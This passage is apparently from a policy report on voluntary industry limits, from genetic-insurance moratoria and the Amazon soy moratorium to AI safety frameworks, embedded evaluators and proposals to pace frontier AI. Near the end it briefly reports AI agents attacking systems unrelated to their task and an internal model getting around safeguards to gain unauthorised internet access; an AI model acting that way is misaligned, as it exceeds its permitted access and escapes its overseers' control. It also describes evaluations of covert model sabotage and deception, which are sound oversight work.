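The mechanisms in this table give the public very little recourse. Anthropic does not have to answer a complaint from someone who believes it has crossed one of its own thresholds and failed to respond. California lets members of the public report a critical safety incident to its emergency services office, but this helps only once something has gone wrong. In the EU, anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, but the authority could do little about a frontier developer's model because only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

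Insurance customers have a complaint route because a breach harms them individually, but a dangerous AI model could harm people who have never used it. Developers could reasonably worry that a complaint route open to anyone would attract thousands of messages about ordinary chatbot errors. They could accept only complaints that name a clause of the safety framework and offer evidence of a breach, then publish their answers.

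### Accusations made in public

Without such a route, critics have gone to the press. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model, but no one was responsible for ruling on the dispute.

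In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching its "high" threshold for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

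OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could base its accusation on a law, SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the accusation still depended on how to read an unclear sentence that OpenAI had written itself.

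### Scoring the companies from outside

Researchers have also tried to measure whether companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring guide for each of eight commitments that companies had made to the US government starting in 2023. They then used the guides to score what 16 companies had publicly disclosed.

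OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study could give companies credit only for what they had disclosed, so a company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. The scores are better evidence of how much outsiders can verify than of how well the companies behaved. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can check.

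The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more recent, but it grades companies on safety in general, so a company could fail it without breaking a promise. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in assessing risks. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, so a signature is a poor guide to a company's overall safety.

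### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have tested AI models for years, usually on terms the developer set. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to go further by letting outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's.

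Embedded evaluators could, in principle, check much of what complaints and public scores miss. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them observing models during training, speaking directly to employees, and verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

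On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, which would publish its risk assessments. METR's team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and works in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, though it can require redactions of some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

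OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own subject.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | The models' internal workings |
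| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | A few models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |

The commitments differ in size. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and hopes to do a fuller assessment in 2027. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

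### Less access than OpenAI promised

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's own access is not comparable. Transluce can ask for more access as the work goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

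Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

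That rule weakens one of the best reasons for having evaluators on site. An employee who is worried about a broken commitment and doesn't trust the internal channel might want to speak to an independent evaluator, but is much less likely to do so if the company has to know first.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He is right on the published terms, although a pilot is a sensible way to begin if OpenAI expands it.

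### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted from both Apollo Research's and Transluce's reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it cannot ask Apollo Research to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

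Transluce accepted a stricter limit. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models, even if it finds serious deception. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee, which is within OpenAI's own structure.

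METR's work at Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

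METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had withheld evidence, and to explain whether its findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

Readers therefore know where the gaps are, which improves on the June arrangement with OpenAI, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. METR has earned some of that trust by publicly disagreeing with Anthropic about whether its models had plausibly crossed the automated-research threshold.

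METR also took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. By contrast, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so even if its evaluators are excellent, it could lose more by giving a harsh verdict than METR would.

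None of this guarantees that a finding will change anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if companies don't give evaluators enough access or resources, or ignore their findings when making decisions. Transluce's published terms do not oblige OpenAI to act on what Transluce finds.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

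Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from every public body. The company already works with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, on the safety of its models. It could let the institute's staff read the full report in confidence, and they could then tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

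## How voluntary limits end through law, defection or competition rules

Australian life insurers followed their own moratorium on genetic test results for just over seven years. On 8 October 2026, it was replaced by a law that bans insurers from using such results against a customer.

In 2018, a parliamentary committee recommended an urgent ban similar in form to the British agreement. The government did not respond. The Financial Services Council (FSC), then the life insurers' trade body, wrote its own, weaker moratorium, which began on 1 July 2019 and was due to expire in June 2024. Tiller, Lacaze and Otlowski (2022), in *The Australian moratorium on genetics and life insurance*, suggest that the FSC's moratorium may have eased the pressure on the government to act.

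### What Australian insurers promised

For policies below certain limits, insurers would not ask for genetic test results or use them against an applicant. Above the limits, they could ask for the result of any genetic test, whatever the disease. The table compares the limits with the average size of individual policies, from the Australian Treasury's *Use of genetic testing results in life insurance underwriting* (2023).

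| Type of cover | Moratorium limit | Average individual policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death | A$500,000 | A$713,959 |
| Total permanent disability | A$500,000 | A$849,128 |
| Trauma or critical illness | A$200,000 | A$207,414 |
| Income protection | A$4,000 a month | A$7,706 |

A few very large policies can raise an average, so these figures don't prove that most customers were above the limits. But the figures leave out cover that people hold through an employer or a pension fund, which also counted towards the limits. In Britain, by contrast, 93% of new life policies fall below the limit.

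Exceeding the limit for one type of cover could also remove the moratorium's protection for another. According to the A-GLIMMER Project's *Australian Genetics and Life Insurance Moratorium* (2022), someone who applied for A$5,000 a month of income protection and only A$100,000 of trauma cover lost the protection for both.

The FSC ran the moratorium without government oversight. The committee that monitored the industry's wider code of practice had imposed only one sanction by 2022. When the moratorium became part of that code in July 2023, the committee could make an insurer pay a charity, but this did not help the customer. Most rejected applicants also could not go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), the country's financial ombudsman, because its rules generally kept it from considering an insurer's refusal to offer cover, as AFCA's *Use of genetic testing results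 in life insurance underwriting* explains.

The problem looked small in the insurers' own figures. In the first half of 2021 they received 846 applications that included a genetic test result. The result made no difference in 653 cases, helped the applicant in 111 and harmed the applicant in 73, all of them above the limits. These figures cannot include people who avoided the test or never applied.

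In October 2022 the FSC removed the moratorium's expiry date and promised that insurers would not later use results from tests taken before or during it. These changes addressed two of the critics' main complaints, but they came too late to save the moratorium.

### What the evaluation found

The Australian government had given researchers A$500,000 in 2020 to find out whether the moratorium worked. Monash University led the project, called A-GLIMMER. Tiller, McInerney-Leo and colleagues (2021), in *Study protocol*, describe its method as a "realist evaluation", which asks what works, for whom and in what circumstances. The researchers set four tests for the moratorium:

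- People affected by it know about it and understand its terms.
- They are confident that insurers follow it and correct breaches.
- Clinics, insurers and research projects update their forms and procedures.
- Insurers follow it in practice.

Monash University's *Laws needed to prevent gene-based life insurance discrimination* reports surveys in which 93% of health professionals, 88% of patients, 78% of the general public and 86% of genetics researchers wanted legislation. The first three figures are based on 149, 340 and 945 answers respectively. The figure for researchers is less certain because only 52 had answered that question by the interim report. The research also included interviews with patients and financial advisers.

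These majorities show that people distrusted the moratorium. The project also found that some insurers had asked about genetic tests when they should not have, but it did not establish how often insurers broke the moratorium. Several of its investigators had helped to found a working group that had already asked the FSC for government oversight. This does not invalidate their surveys, but it means they were not neutral on the question.

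After the moratorium began, 39% of health professionals still had patients who delayed a predictive test because of life insurance, and 18% had patients who declined one. The professionals reported a small improvement, so the moratorium may have helped a little. Sixty percent of the researchers considered insurance a barrier to recruiting participants.

Part of the problem was that few patients knew about the moratorium. Although 86% of the health professionals surveyed knew about it, only 16% of the patients in *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* did, so it could not reassure most patients. A law may not do much better without publicity. In one American survey, fewer than 20% of the public knew about the federal law against genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment.

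The A-GLIMMER Project's 2023 *Final Stakeholder Report of the Australian Genetics and Life Insurance Moratorium* called the moratorium inadequate and recommended a legal prohibition.

### The ban

The FSC rejected that recommendation, according to Insurance News' *Research backs case for laws around genetic testing results*. But a newer trade body, the Council of Australian Life Insurers (CALI), was taking over from it. CALI's members had 99% of the market, and by November 2023 it supported regulation. In a submission on AFCA's rules, CALI (2026) wrote that its members had consistently advocated a legislated ban. Insurers had some reason to want a ban, because it would apply to every competitor and because the moratorium was damaging the industry's reputation without winning much public confidence.

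The Treasury considered a total ban, a ban with exceptions as in Britain, and a higher financial limit, perhaps A$1.5 million for death cover. It was concerned that under either of the last two options, some results could still count against some customers, so doctors and researchers would have to keep warning people about insurance, and the warning might deter them from testing. The government announced in September 2024 that it would ban all use of adverse genetic test results. Parliament passed the law on 1 April 2026.

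Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, sets out the terms. An insurer may not ask for genetic test results, ask whether someone has had a test, or request a full medical file that might contain results. Customers can volunteer a good result if they consent in writing and the insurer does not use it to their disadvantage. Insurers may still ask about diseases that a doctor has diagnosed, even if a genetic test led to the diagnosis.

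The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the financial regulator, enforces the ban. It can seek a criminal fine of up to 60 penalty units, the standard amounts Australian law uses to set fines, or a civil penalty of up to 5,000 units. The larger penalty is A$1.65 million, according to *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (Cueto, 2026). Companies can face a higher maximum, according to the *Introduction* to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's report on the bill.

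The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) changed its rules so that it could hear complaints about adverse genetic test results from the day the ban on their use began. Libatique's *Brokers take note as AFCA gains power to hear genetic testing complaints* (2026) describes this as a formal route for consumers. The government must review the law every five years, according to the Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026).

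The ban has gaps. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Key issues* records three objections that the bill's supporters and critics raised:

- **Existing customers.** The ban covers decisions that insurers make after it starts. Jane Tiller, who led A-GLIMMER, objected that people who had honestly disclosed a bad result would keep paying extra, or would have to cancel and apply again when they were older.
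- **Guesswork.** The Australian Human Rights Commission feared that insurers could infer a result from a customer's medical care. Frequent breast scans, for example, might suggest a high-risk gene variant.
- **Cost.** The Financial Advice Association Australia pointed out that people with a bad result can now buy as much cover as they like, which could raise prices for everyone.

The third objection is the old concern about anti-selection, and the evidence is mixed. The Treasury cites an American study in which people were up to five times more likely to buy long-term care insurance after a positive Huntington's test. It also cites actuarial reports for Canada's privacy commissioner predicting that a ban would have a negligible effect on the market. Anti-selection is most plausible for Huntington's, and Australia's ban does not include the exception that Britain makes for it. The ban has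 been in force for two months, which is far too short a time to show whether this matters.

### Why Britain's agreement survived

British and Australian insurers made similar promises, neither of them legally binding. The most important difference was probably how broad the exceptions were. A British woman with a gene variant linked to breast cancer can buy £600,000 of life cover without disclosing the variant. Under the Australian moratorium, she would have had to disclose it, if asked, to buy A$600,000 of cover, which is worth little more than half as much. British doctors can therefore reassure almost every patient who is not considering a Huntington's test, whereas Australian doctors had to ask how much insurance a patient might someday want.

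Britain also excludes genetic test results from research at every level of cover. Australian insurers treated them like any other genetic test result when cover exceeded the limits, so scientists had to discuss insurance with potential participants.

The government's role also mattered. British ministers are a party to the Code, so critics can press them to change it at the next review. Australian critics asked the FSC for changes. It accepted three of their suggestions on the draft, including removing a question about whether applicants were planning a test, but rejected government oversight. Their remaining option was to campaign for a law, though they might have accepted a formal agreement between the government and the industry. In the A-GLIMMER survey, 95% of the health professionals thought Australia needed such an agreement, slightly more than wanted legislation.

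Nobody has shown that the British public trusts its insurers more than Australians trust theirs. The UK government has only anecdotal evidence about people who delay tests, and it has never funded a study like A-GLIMMER. Such a study might find many worried patients in Britain too, so the Code may have lasted partly because nobody has looked very hard for them.

Australia's insurers removed the expiry date from their moratorium on using genetic test results in 2022, and within two years the government had decided on a ban. The lack of an expiry date therefore does little to explain why a voluntary limit lasts.

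### Germany, the Netherlands and Canada

German insurers promised in 2001 not to use predictive genetic test results for life policies of up to €250,000, and later extended the promise to the end of 2011. The Genetic Diagnosis Act replaced the promise in February 2010, before it expired. The law kept the insurers' basic design but raised the limit to €300,000 and added penalties. An industry that has followed a limit voluntarily for eight years would find it hard to argue that the same limit in law would ruin it.

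Dutch insurers adopted a moratorium in 1990, and the Medical Examinations Act followed in 1998. Like the German law, the Act has a financial limit, but below that limit it also bars insurers from asking about hereditary disease in the family. British insurers still use such questions to learn about genetic risk.

Canadian insurers' voluntary limit was too narrow and came too late to prevent a legal ban. In January 2017 they announced that from 2018 they would stop using genetic test results for life policies of up to C$250,000. The Senate had already passed a bill to ban the practice altogether, and the House of Commons passed it in March despite the cabinet's opposition. The Genetic Non-Discrimination Act allows fines of up to C$1 million and prison sentences of up to five years. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the act as constitutional by five votes to four.

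British insurers had faced the same threat of legislation in 2001 but made a better offer before any bill was close to passing. If a voluntary promise is meant to prevent a law, its timing may matter as much as its terms.

Legislation is not inevitable, though. Tiller, Lacaze and Otlowski cite a 2017 survey of 20 countries by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body. It found that insurers in Finland, Greece and Japan did not ask for genetic results, although no outside rule prohibited this.

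### The Amazon soy moratorium

A voluntary limit can also draw opposition because it works. In July 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, the main companies buying Brazilian soybeans agreed not to buy any grown on Amazon land cleared after that month. They later moved the cutoff to July 2008 to match a date in Brazil's forest law. They renewed the agreement repeatedly until 2016, when they made it indefinite.

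Satellites let analysts check compliance by comparing images of newly cleared land with those of soy fields and identifying the farms where the two overlapped. The buyers refused soy from those farms, and outside auditors examined the buyers' purchases. A working group of companies and environmental organisations supervised the system, and Brazil's environment ministry later joined the group.

Gibbs and colleagues (2015), in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, found that nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the agreement. By 2014 the share was about 1%. Brazil was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly in those years, so the moratorium cannot explain the whole drop. Heilmayr and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium Reduced Deforestation*, tried to separate the two effects by comparing places the moratorium should have affected with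 places it should not have. They estimated that it prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first decade, give or take 9,000. Even the low end is almost six times the area of Greater London.

Farmers resented the agreement because it was stricter than the law. Brazilian law lets landowners in the Amazon forest clear up to a fifth of their property, but a farmer who did so still could not sell soy from that land to most of the big traders.

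Farmers' groups and their allies attacked the soy moratorium through state tax law and competition law. Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, passed a law in 2024 withdrawing tax breaks from companies whose agreements went further than environmental law required. In August 2025, officials at Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered the traders to suspend the moratorium while it investigated them as a possible cartel. The officials objected that competing traders were sharing commercially sensitive information and jointly setting the terms on which they would buy.

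A judge blocked the order a week later. In September CADE's tribunal postponed the suspension until January 2026, and in November a Supreme Court justice halted the proceedings. So the competition case had not ended the moratorium when the state's tax law took effect in January. That month the association of vegetable oil companies, whose members include the largest traders, announced it was leaving the agreement.

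Competition law weakened the moratorium, but the traders seem to have left because of the threat of higher taxes. Firms that kept the promise faced legal and financial risks that firms outside it did not, and the environment ministry's participation did not protect them from another part of the state.

### One distiller breaks ranks

In 1936 American liquor companies agreed not to advertise on radio, and in 1948 they extended the rule to television. The agreement lasted for decades but did not cover beer and wine, whose makers advertised heavily. By the 1990s spirits had been losing customers for years.

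In June 1996 Seagram, one of the largest distillers, broadcast a commercial for its Crown Royal whisky on a television station in Texas. President Clinton criticised the company, but its competitors did not try to make it comply with the industry's voluntary ban on broadcast advertising. In November their trade association dropped the ban for everyone.

The 60-year-old promise ended within five months of the first defection because the other distillers had little reason to defend it. They shared the defector's complaint about beer and would now also lose sales to a direct competitor. The major television networks continued to refuse liquor advertisements for years afterwards. A restraint can outlast the industry's agreement if another industry that controls access to customers keeps to it.

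### From a research pause to graded rules

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research ended in a more orderly way. Scientists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that bacteria carrying new genes might spread disease. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert genes from viruses, including viruses that cause tumours in animals.

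The letter also proposed an international meeting to decide what should happen next. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, but that scientists should still not attempt the most dangerous experiments.

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into official guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. The agency relaxed the rules over the following years as evidence grew that most experiments were safer than people had feared.

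The pause succeeded partly because it was narrow and the scientists had planned how to end it. They also depended on public grants, so the agency that funded their work could make them follow the guidelines, while private companies followed them voluntarily. An AI pause would be harder to enforce because companies pay for most frontier research themselves.

### Turning safety frameworks into legal duties

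AI laws have so far made frontier developers' voluntary frameworks compulsory without specifying most of their content. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, assesses catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and uses outside reviewers. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

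These duties resemble what the companies promised in Seoul in 2024. The main change is that a developer can now face a penalty for ignoring its own framework or making false statements about it. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Neither state tells a developer where to set its thresholds or requires it to stop when a model crosses one. If a company's published legal framework includes a promise to pause, the state can enforce that promise until the company amends the framework. The risk of enforcement gives cautious companies a reason to promise less in the framework. They can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic did so in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and described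 its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The EU's code of practice gives developers one way to show compliance. A company that signs the code's safety chapter commits to deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead, and to withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model if they are not.

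This is the closest current law comes to the old voluntary promises to pause. The developer still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can question them. A company that refuses to sign the code still has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

### Whether AI developers may agree to pause

A company may stop training models on its own, but agreeing with rivals to stop is much riskier because competition law generally forbids competitors from jointly limiting what they produce. Customers could sue, arguing that the pause denied them better products and let the leading companies charge more for existing ones. In the United States, private parties that win such a case can recover three times their losses.

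Good intentions may not protect a voluntary moratorium from competition law. A society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI developers could argue that a short pause to fix a specific danger is different from a permanent ban on price competition. They might be right, but a court could disagree, and losing would be expensive.

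Informal encouragement from the government does not remove the antitrust risk. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. A pause that companies agreed at a White House meeting would have the same weakness unless a law authorised it.

European law is somewhat more flexible. It allows an agreement that restricts competition if the benefits are large enough, consumers get a fair share of them, the restriction is necessary and some competition remains. In 2000 the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. Customers would save on electricity, and the manufacturers could still compete on everything else.

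A pause in frontier AI would be harder to justify in these terms. The main benefit would be a lower chance of a catastrophe, which is harder to measure than an electricity bill. The companies would also have to show that something milder, such as shared testing standards, would not be enough.

How the companies coordinate affects the danger. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe four ways for developers to stop when tests reveal a dangerous ability:

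1. Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
2. Developers sign an agreement to pause together.
3. They all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests.
4. The law requires them to test their models and to pause.

The first is the safest under competition law but does the least to address the fear of falling behind. The second solves that problem but looks the most like a cartel. A shared auditor would help with one of CADE's objections to the soy traders, because developers could prove they had stopped without showing confidential plans to their rivals. They would still have agreed to restrict output, though.

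Conditional promises fall between independent action and agreement. If one company announces that it will pause when its rivals do, and they then pause, each can say that it acted alone. A prosecutor could reply that the announcement was an offer and the rivals' pause was an acceptance. Such promises work better when companies describe precisely what they expect from one another, but that precision also makes them look more like an agreement.

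American developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The letter would help, but states and customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against competition claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies for the COVID-19 pandemic. Using it to slow an industry would stretch the law considerably, so Congress would do better to write an exemption for AI that specifies what it is for, how long it lasts and who supervises it.

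The fourth option avoids the problem, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with one another. The Netherlands did something similar with coal. In 2013 its competition authority objected to a plan for power companies to jointly close five old plants, because it calculated that customers would lose more from higher prices than they would gain from cleaner air. The government then set efficiency standards that the plants could not meet, and all five had closed by 2017.

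## Proposals for an industry-wide pause on frontier AI

In the coordinated pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, one developer's failed safety test stops its competitors as well. The scheme has five steps:

1. Frontier AI models undergo tests for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the dangerous capability and pause related work.
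4. Developers analyse the capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. They resume the work only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

A developer that reports a failed test under its own safety framework holds back only itself. Under coordinated pausing, its rivals stop too, so honest reporting puts it at much less of a disadvantage. However, every rival also learns from the notice that the dangerous ability is within reach.

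The pause has no fixed length, which is sensible if the danger is real, because time alone doesn't make a model safe. But a company that has paused for months has a strong reason to argue that its precautions are adequate, so someone else should judge them. Alaga and Schuett considered the scheme promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law.

### What AI companies' employees asked for

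In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. It doesn't ask any company to stop. The employees argued that the world might need the option to gain time, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

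The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Such senior people probably signed partly because the request was modest, since someone who opposes slowing down today can still want a way to slow down later. Some wanted more, including John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, who wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

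In early September, a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the laboratories to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that they would negotiate together and third parties could verify. The statement presented the framework as an addition to government action, not a replacement for it.

### Amodei's plan

When people first proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two developments changed his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

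His September essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step alone. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

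The November essay outlined a federal law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The most novel part was a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait.

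A wait of 60 days sets research back by less than 60 days, because the company keeps using its previous model. Suppose that model lets researchers work at twice their unaided speed, so they do 120 days' worth of unaided work during the wait. With the new model, at 2.5 times their unaided speed, they would have needed 48 days for the same work, so the wait sets them back 12 days. These delays add up because the wait applies to each new model.

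Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months. Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, his waiting period would add about a third of a year.

Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reached similar figures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimating that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to five months. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate, so their similar results do not confirm each other.

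Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company keeps it up throughout the acceleration. The pledge exempts safety work, since it restricts only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Anthropic decides which research that is. The distinction will often be difficult to draw, because a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it better at research.

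### What the other chief executives endorsed

The heads of three rival companies endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours of its publication on Saturday 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through".

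The endorsements did not define "slow", set a start date, or commit any company to stop if another did. Altman was the most concrete. He said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, and that it did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed their conduct. Anthropic delayed its next model, paused general releases of new frontier models, and moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 others are following, including several of the company's most senior capabilities leads. These reassignments may matter more than the delay in training. In Lifland's model, postponing the first stage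 of training by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants for the whole industry. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors to keep pace. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the announcement.

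OpenAI's main delay came in September, when it postponed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such limits would need a common scale of intelligence, and developers already disagree about how to measure much narrower abilities.

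The day before Amodei's second essay, a Google DeepMind leader attributed some of the company's gains to AI systems helping to build their successors, a process Amodei wants to slow.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) quotes its central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is almost the opposite of a joint pause, in which each company is also responsible for what its rivals do.

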